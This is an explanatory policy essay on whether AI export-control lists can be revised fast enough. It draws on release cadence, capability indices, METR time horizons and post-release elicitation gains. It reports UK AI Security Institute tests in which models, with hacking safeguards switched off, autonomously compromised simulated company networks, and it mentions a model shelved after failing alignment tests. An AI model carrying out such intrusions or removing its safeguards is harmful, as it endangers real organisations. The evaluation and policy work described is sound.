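# Can the revision of technology control lists keep pace with AI?

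## What a control list is and what it means for one to keep pace

A technology control list is a list of items, substances, technologies or thresholds that determines what is banned, needs a licence or must be declared. Governments keep such lists for missiles, nerve agents, centrifuge parts, encryption products and advanced computer chips, among many other things. Whether these lists can also govern artificial intelligence (AI) depends a good deal on how fast governments can revise them. AI models change from month to month, but governments revise the main international lists once a year at most.

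The appeal of a control list is that people can look up whether an item is on it. Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes* describes the strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 states that coordinate their missile exports. The category covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. An engineer can work out from a rocket's design whether it falls in that category, and an inspector can check the answer. A rule against exporting "dangerous missiles" would leave both guessing, and each government could interpret it differently.

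The drawback of this clarity is that items left off the list can generally be traded freely. Many countries make an exception through a catch-all control, which covers unlisted items when the exporter knows of a dangerous end use or user. But for most shipments, the exporter checks the list, does not find the product there, and sends it.

Control lists can rest on very different legal foundations. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is an informal group of 42 states that agree on common lists of conventional arms and of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. The states decide by consensus and the lists bind them only politically, as Brockmann explains, so an exporter has to obey an entry only after a national government has put it into law. The group also has no formal way to enforce compliance, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, an overview by the Nuclear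 Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, is a treaty, and its members give up chemical weapons altogether. An annex sorts chemicals into three schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what international inspectors may visit. (The ban itself reaches further than the schedules and covers any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon.)

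The Commerce Control List is national law. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains it and can change it without another country's agreement.

### What an AI entry could name

A missile has a range and a payload. It is less obvious which property of an AI model an official should write down.

One candidate for control is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model, so a licence for exporting weights resembles a licence for exporting a machine. An entry on weights becomes less effective as the files spread. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, a licence requirement can no longer restrict access to it. An entry that names particular models loses effect even faster, because it omits later releases and a buyer who trains the listed weights a little further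 ends up with a different file. In practice, an entry on weights needs a second criterion to specify which weights it covers.

The usual second criterion is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make the model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. For a model's main training run, engineers often estimate the total by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (the word fragments the model learns from) and then by six. By this estimate, training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP.

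A training-compute threshold is a limit in FLOP above which a model or training run falls under a rule. Its great attraction is that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. But compute is only a proxy for danger, so a fixed threshold can become too lax and too strict at the same time. When researchers find a way to reach the same ability with half the compute, a threshold at 10^26 FLOP misses models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that are as capable as those it was set to cover. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, ordinary, harmless models cross the threshold.

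An entry based on a tested ability comes closer to what people fear. It might cover any model that can, in a set trial, break into a defended company network without help. More efficient training does not make this entry outdated, because the entry does not mention training. But the test does become outdated, because after a model's release users get more ability out of it through better prompts, tools and surrounding software, a process the field calls elicitation. A model that looked harmless in a March trial may be able to do much more by autumn with the same weights.

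Officials also have to define the ability precisely enough to test it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes marking one boundary where a behaviour is definitely acceptable and another where it is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This is easier for a system copying itself without human approval, which involves identifiable actions, than for "power-seeking", where it is unclear whether even a persuasive answer to a question should count. An exporter also cannot simply look up such an ability on a data sheet, because somebody has to test for it first.

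The remaining option is to list a use rather than a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans public social scoring regardless of the model used. Such an entry goes out of date most slowly because it applies equally to more capable models, though it will miss harmful uses that its drafters didn't foresee. It also does the least to stop dangerous models from spreading. It governs only what people do with models they already have, and it is unlikely to deter someone who is already willing to break the law by carrying out an attack.

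### The five stages of revision lag

The revision lag is the time from when a new risk appears to when a changed list entry binds those it covers. It has five stages: noticing the risk, drafting a proposal, deciding on it, bringing the change into force, and implementing it nationally.

In an invented example, a group of states requires a licence to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. When the entry was written, the states' experts believed that a model needed about 4 × 10^26 FLOP of training before it could break into a power company's network on its own. At the start of January in year one, a laboratory finds a training method that produces the same ability with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The new risk appears then, and the delay in responding to it is counted from that point, although no official knows about it yet.

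The government doesn't notice the change until May. Its testing institute first has to obtain a model made with the new method, test it and persuade a ministry that the old threshold is now too close to the point at which models become dangerous.

Drafting takes until September. Officials must decide whether compute from later rounds of training counts toward a model's total, how an exporter who did not train the model can know that total, and where to set the new threshold. They propose 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

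The group decides at its annual meeting in December. One member, whose leading firm sells models just above the proposed figure, insists on 5 × 10^25, and the group adopts it.

Entry into force follows on 1 March of year two, to give firms time to prepare.

Each government still has to implement the change nationally, and until it does, its exporters can carry on as before. The quickest government publishes its regulation at the start of June in year two, 17 months after the risk appeared. The slowest publishes in January of year three, after 24 months. For the seven months in between, firms in the slowest country can lawfully ship items that are already controlled in the quickest.

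How much each stage matters depends on the system. Under Wassenaar the fourth stage hardly exists, because agreement creates no legal duty, so nearly everything depends on the fifth, which can be slow. The Wassenaar states agreed on controls for surveillance tools in December 2013, but according to NTI's chronology, the US government did not propose rules to carry them out until May 2015. When the United States changes its own list unilaterally, it does not need other governments to agree, and the last three stages can be completed in a single publication. A change to the chemical schedules binds the treaty's members under international law, but a chemical company is still bound by its national statute.

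Noticing is the hardest stage to measure because nobody records the day a risk appeared, whereas proposals and regulations are dated. Anyone measuring a real lag has to pick a stand-in for that day, such as the first public demonstration.

### What keeping pace means

An entry's safety margin is the distance between the level states set for it and the level at which the danger begins. In the invented case, the margin was initially a factor of four. A list keeps pace if the revised entry becomes binding before AI has used up the old entry's safety margin.

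Suppose that training methods keep improving after that first January, so that the compute needed for the break-in halves every year. It is 2 × 10^26 FLOP in January of year one and 10^26, exactly the old line, in January of year two. From then on, a firm can export a dangerous model without a licence. The revised entry takes effect five months too late in the quickest country and twelve months too late in the slowest. By January of year three, the compute needed has fallen to 5 × 10^25, which is the new line, so the slowest country's revised rule has no margin left on the day it takes effect.

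Faster revision is only one way to solve this problem. If the states had originally set the line at 2.5 × 10^25, the danger would not have reached it until January of year four, and even a 24-month lag would have left a year to spare. However, they would also have required licences for a great many harmless models.

Requiring that a list never be out of date would be a much stronger standard, and every real list would fail it. Brockmann records that in 2022 the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, added four marine toxins to its lists and removed cholera toxin. The day before, the lists could be described as out of date on five counts. The outdated cholera entry created some paperwork for exporters. Under the weaker standard, the missing toxins mattered only if someone could have turned one into a weapon before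 they were added.

The weaker standard is also difficult to apply, because someone has to decide where the danger begins. For AI, experts' estimates of that point can differ by large factors. Someone who sets it lower will conclude from the same list and dates that the margin is already gone.

### The pacing problem and the call for red lines

The worry that law trails technology is much older than today's AI models. Legal scholars call it the pacing problem, a name associated above all with Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, who edited a 2011 book on it with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant attributed the problem both to laws, which tend to be written as if technology stood still, and to legislatures, agencies and courts, which have become slower to adjust. *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres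 warned in July 2026, as a UN dialogue on AI governance opened in Geneva, that AI is advancing faster than governments can measure or regulate it. Such a claim is hard to test for law in general but easier to test for control lists, because most stages of their revision have recorded dates.

On 22 September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. This made the question practical, because the campaign was asking for something very like a control list. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley organised the call. More than 300 prominent figures have since signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to head the organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention.

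The Global Call for AI Red Lines defines red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It endorses no particular ones, and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Some of the examples on its site would need revising much sooner than others. A ban on handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system could stand for decades. But a ban on developers deploying systems whose persuasive powers "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" to manipulate large populations would require regulators to keep measuring both the systems and the experts. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of an earlier series of international dialogues on AI safety, describes its own list as non-exhaustive and includes a promise to build on it as the technology develops.

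In early December 2026, with less than a month to go, governments have not agreed on any such red lines. Much of the year went into the first two stages. In February The Future Society, one of the organisers, published *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which was still surveying candidate areas, from loss of control and cyberattack to autonomous weapons. On 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still urging governments to agree on red lines, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

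Two weeks later 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want mandatory testing before deployment, and they ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They do not specify those thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed.

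American opposition to global governance of AI makes a binding list unlikely soon. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly his country "totally rejects" any move towards a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the next day, at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against any drift "toward global governance". It also records a narrow US–China deal about AI incidents.

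In November, six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which promises evaluation tools and methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call sets no shared risk limits, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's complaint that it lacks teeth. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even the framework could therefore arrive almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline for working red lines.

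## How often frontier AI models are released and how fast they improve

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, lists about 60 AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released between January 2025 and mid-August 2026. The count alone is misleading because many of these are cheap, fast versions that can do less than a model the same company already sold. Releases that raise the limit of what models can do matter most for a control list.

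The table below therefore includes a release only if it beat every earlier model from the same company on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one general score. Point releases, such as GPT-5.4 after GPT-5.3, must meet the same standard as new generations. If a company released several versions on one day, the table lists only the best. The dates are Epoch's, except for Claude Fable 5.1. Its date is calculated from day counts in machine-learning researcher Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses a different index.

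| Release date | Company | Model | Epoch score | Days since company's previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Jan 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 136.2 | – |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | – |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 69 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147.1 | – |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | 87 |
| 5 Jun 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 145.8 | 66 |
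| 10 Jun 2025 | OpenAI | o3-pro | 147.5 | 55 |
| 5 Aug 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.4 | 75 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 58 |
| 29 Sep 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 55 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 61 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 166 |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 56 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 65 |
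| 5 Feb 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 56 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 73 |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 93 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 28 |
| 16 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 70 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 49 |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 42 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 12 |
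| 13 Aug 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 175 |
| 1 Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 84 |

The median gap between entries is 56 days for OpenAI, 70 for Anthropic and 93 for Google, and 17 days for the three combined. Only about half of these models were the best available from any company. A new model took the overall lead on Epoch's index eleven times between 31 March 2025 and 9 June 2026, with a median gap of 48 days.

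Some of the improvements are tiny. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points above GPT-5, while Epoch's 90% interval for its score spans more than three points. GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July 2026, fell less than a point short of inclusion in the table, and including it would move OpenAI's median only to 57 days. The medians also exclude gaps that have not yet ended. By mid-August, when Epoch's list ends, OpenAI had gone 112 days without a new best score.

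All three companies have since released newer models. On 17 November, the programmer Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, which was already out.

Companies sometimes hold a model back. OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-6 Astra to add safeguards against hacking, according to the security firm MindFort. In September 2026 it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale about seven weeks after that report, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra interrupted the series only briefly.

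### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how much they improve by the length of the tasks they can complete, mostly in software. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, an average that one very slow worker distorts less than the ordinary mean. Models then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

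AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein, discusses Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. The model should succeed at about half the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The model itself may need much more or much less time.

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. After an update in early 2026, its estimate for recent models was about 3.5 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, calculates that this means growth of roughly 10 times a year instead of 3.3. But the estimate depends a good deal on which models are included. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) fitted METR's data for closed and open models separately and got doubling times of 5.5 and 3.9 months, respectively.

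METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. It acknowledged in its February progress report that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026), and Mozilla puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A horizon longer than most of the tasks is largely an extrapolation. In April Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's well-known chart might soon be obsolete. In November METR put the difficulty in the headline of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". I would therefore treat a doubling time of three and a half to five and a half months as a rough range for models up to early 2026, and infer little from it about the newest ones.

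### Epoch's index

Epoch's index combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single scale, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. But models from neighbouring years are tested on some of the same benchmarks, and a statistical model can use that overlap to place GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 on one scale. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

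Epoch fits a straight line to the scores of models that held the record on its index when they were released. The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Before that, it rose by 6 points a year. The index has no doubling time because the record rises by a steady number of points, not a steady percentage.

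It is doubtful that 14 points always represent the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike the Celsius scale, no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. If Lewis is right, the index can rank models, but a claim that progress has doubled in speed depends partly on how Epoch built the scale.

The speed-up does appear in other data. In an earlier report, from April 2026, Epoch found it in three of the four measures it examined. The exception was a machine-learning test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers' recent training had not focused on such conditions.

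Progress also sped up at different times at different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Officials who plan around an industry-wide average could therefore be surprised by how fast one company's models improve.

### Pretraining loss

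A language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the overall loss is the average over all tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

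In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

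The cause of the change is less clear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI struggled with pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and made two years of ordinary research gains at once. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up and should flatten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, expects progress to keep accelerating, but reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen code is small. The steep line also covers less than a year, so it is weak evidence about 2027.

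Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and stressed that loss does not depend on this stage. The gains can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

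OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. By Mowshowitz's reading of the data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would have counted as nearly equal under a limit on loss alone, although they were released almost three years apart. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that laboratories would respond to such a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

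The sharp bend in OpenAI's loss does not appear in Epoch's index or in MCI, another capability index. As a possible explanation, METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### Dangerous abilities can arrive in jumps

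A control list deals with particular dangerous abilities, which may not grow as smoothly as an index. The clearest evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models on simulated company networks.

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can complete a simulated attack on The Last Ones, a network that represents a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

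The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models in the title had compromised it in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

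| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result does not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. But OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding in about four months, between the release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and the institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

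Steady progress can produce a jump like this when a task has many steps. Digital Watch describes The Last Ones as a 32-step attack. If a model must complete 32 steps in a row and has a 90% chance of success at each, it completes the whole chain about 3% of the time. At 95% per step this rises to about 19%, and at 99% to about 72%. These figures are only illustrative, because real models can retry a failed step, but they show why a tester who records only complete successes may see almost no progress until shortly before a model becomes dangerous.

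### How soon open-weight models catch up

A licence requirement for exporting model weights becomes much less effective once someone publishes equally capable weights. Raschka estimates how long this takes by finding the best open-weight model's score, then the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

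The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Mozilla's report gives a lag of about four months on both Epoch's index and METR's tasks.

The delay is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) makes the same kind of comparison using a version of Epoch's index that covers cyber abilities. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that delay held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber abilities between mid-May and mid-June 2027, though this projection relies on one index and could easily be wrong by months. With such a model available, the institute's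 tests without safeguards would be much closer to real use, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to train its safeguards away.

### What the measures miss

Outsiders can measure only the models they can access. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true delay longer than his figures. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model that Cotra and Denain left out of their fit, and Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra. A government that starts work on a list entry when a model goes on sale may therefore start months after the ability first existed.

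High scores can also overstate what a model would achieve outside a test. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. For an attacker, though, an ugly program that works once may be enough. Even so, real companies have defenders who respond to attacks, which Zero Energy did not.

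A score can understate the danger too, because elicitation goes on after the test.

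## How much a model gains after release

Elicitation can keep increasing what people get out of a model long after its release, even if its weights never change. The post-release gain is how much a model's capabilities improve between its release and a later date. Officials who use a release-day test to decide whether to put a model on a control list have to guess how large that gain will be.

### How people improve a finished model

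The cheapest way to improve a released model is to change the prompt. For example, models solve more maths problems when the prompt includes a few problems worked out step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It needs no further training, though the model writes more text per answer.

Tools help in a different way, by letting a model act and see the results. A model without tools can write a program but can't test it, while one with a command line can run the program, read the error message and try again. Agent software, also called a scaffold or harness, passes the commands and results back and forth. The simplest kind repeatedly prompts the model for an action, carries it out and shows the model the result. More elaborate kinds also manage the model's notes or divide a job among several copies of it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples.

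Users can also ask for many attempts and keep the best one. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. Real attempts tend to fail in similar ways, which lowers this chance, and someone still has to recognise the right answer. A hacker can often do so by checking whether a break-in worked.

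Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on a small set of chosen examples. Users can also use more computing power on each task by letting the model reason for longer or take more steps.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A five-point rise on a maths test is hard to compare with a five-point rise on a coding test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) therefore converts such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match an improvement made by other means. If a model trained with compute *C* performs, once enhanced, as well as an ordinary model trained with compute *C′*, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

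Toolformer is one example. It is a version of GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion weights, that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Training GPT-J had taken 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. That is about 21 times as much compute as GPT-J, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original training. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, even though it had a translation tool, so its gain there was about 1.

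Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques of the time into five types. They mostly searched published results for cases in which a small enhanced model had beaten a larger unenhanced one, and ran no experiments themselves. The table gives an example of each type.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of original training | Cost per use, as multiple of the usual |
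|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Agent software | LATS | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
| Choosing among attempts | A second model rates 100 solutions | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Better data for fine-tuning | Explanations written by a larger model | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1 |

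Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, some improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost.

Most of these gains apply to a narrow set of tasks, whereas more training compute tends to help on all kinds of tasks. The gains also can't simply be multiplied together. Doing so for a browser, chain of thought and a second model that rates solutions gives a factor of about 3,000, but nobody has shown a combined gain that large, and Davidson and colleagues left open how much such techniques help when combined. They also found smaller gains from chain of thought when they used results from more recent models.

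SaferAI, an organisation that works on quantitative risk assessments of AI models, tried to turn these snapshots into a forecast of how much more capable an open-weight or stolen model would become as people kept adding enhancements. Its researchers arrived at only very rough rates of improvement, which they attributed to problems with compute-equivalent gain as a measure, guesses for many of the inputs, and reliance on an "average task" that they could not define well. They concluded that a better forecast would need experiments, especially on how enhancements combine and on dangerous abilities.

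Another estimate, from Anthropic and cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), is that such enhancements improve efficiency about threefold a year. It is also informal, and it describes progress across the field, so an official can't use it to predict what will happen to a particular model.

### The developer's share and the outsiders' share

In March 2024 METR published an experiment that measured the gains from a developer's own later training separately from those from outsiders' efforts. Its 195 tasks included building a simple web server, repairing faulty ones, answering hard science questions and completing two easy hacking exercises.

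METR tested successive versions of GPT-4 with the same basic agent software. The model succeeded 5% of the time straight after pretraining, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. OpenAI's further training had made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR then kept the June version fixed and improved the software by adding tools, rewriting the prompts and having a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

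Only part of the first gain came after release, because OpenAI had already done some of this training when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. The eight points gained by outsiders are closer to what a list-maker needs to know, but METR thought they might be too low. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, and it left many obvious techniques untried. Its tasks also did not focus on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for improvement.

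Developers have since found much larger gains in models they had already released. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and the first version of its reasoning model o1 in September. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that moving from GPT-4o to o1 improved results on maths and science tests as much as using about ten times more training compute would have. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute. Epoch had to assume that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and its estimates for a similar pair of Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times. If the assumption is right, OpenAI achieved this gain about four months after releasing GPT-4o, although it sold the result as a new model.

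Sometimes a model improves without a change of name. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) received a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, shortly after reporting on the first. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version broke all the way through Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had beaten, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that jumps in ability "do not always require new model releases".

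### Better software around current models

The largest recent gains from agent software come from fitting it to one kind of work. *StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite the software around another copy of itself. It read records of failed tasks and proposed changes, and the system kept those that raised the score. With no change to its weights, GPT-5.4's score rose from 40% to 75% on diagnosing computer failures, from 23% to 44% on IT support and from 57% to 83% on finance work. In all three areas, GPT-5.4 with the improved software beat its successor, GPT-5.5, with the default software.

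Much of this gain may reflect a poor starting point. On the IT support tasks, OpenAI's standard Codex software scored 41.7%, only two points below the specially fitted version. The same may be true of *HarnessX* (2026), which raised GPT-5.4 from 45.5% to 63.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), lists GPT-5.4 at 78.2% on that benchmark with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple program. The two scores may cover different selections of bugs, but the gap suggests that the software HarnessX started from was holding the model back.

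*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading models to improve agent software for four kinds of task, and found that software that started out weak improved far more than software that started out strong. In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), ten rounds of attempted improvements did not improve the performance of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already solved 70.8% of a set of command-line tasks.

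The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* takes the opposite view, arguing that much of the improvement people noticed in real work came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR misses it by testing models in its own software. But METR had tested both programs. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 did not do significantly better in Claude Code than in METR's own general-purpose software, and neither did GPT-5 in Codex. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. METR acknowledges that these programs may be more useful in ordinary work, where a person often checks in on the agent.

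The following table shows how soon after release these gains appeared. It counts the months to publication, so the gains themselves came somewhat earlier.

| Model | What changed | Months since release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | Better agent software, METR | 9 | 30% to 38%, not significant |
| GPT-5 | Codex in place of METR's own software, METR | 6 | No significant change |
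| GPT-5.4 | Software fitted to coding tasks, *HarnessX* | 3 | 45.5% to 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software fitted to office and IT tasks, Esakkiraja and colleagues | 5 | Gains of 20 to 35 points |

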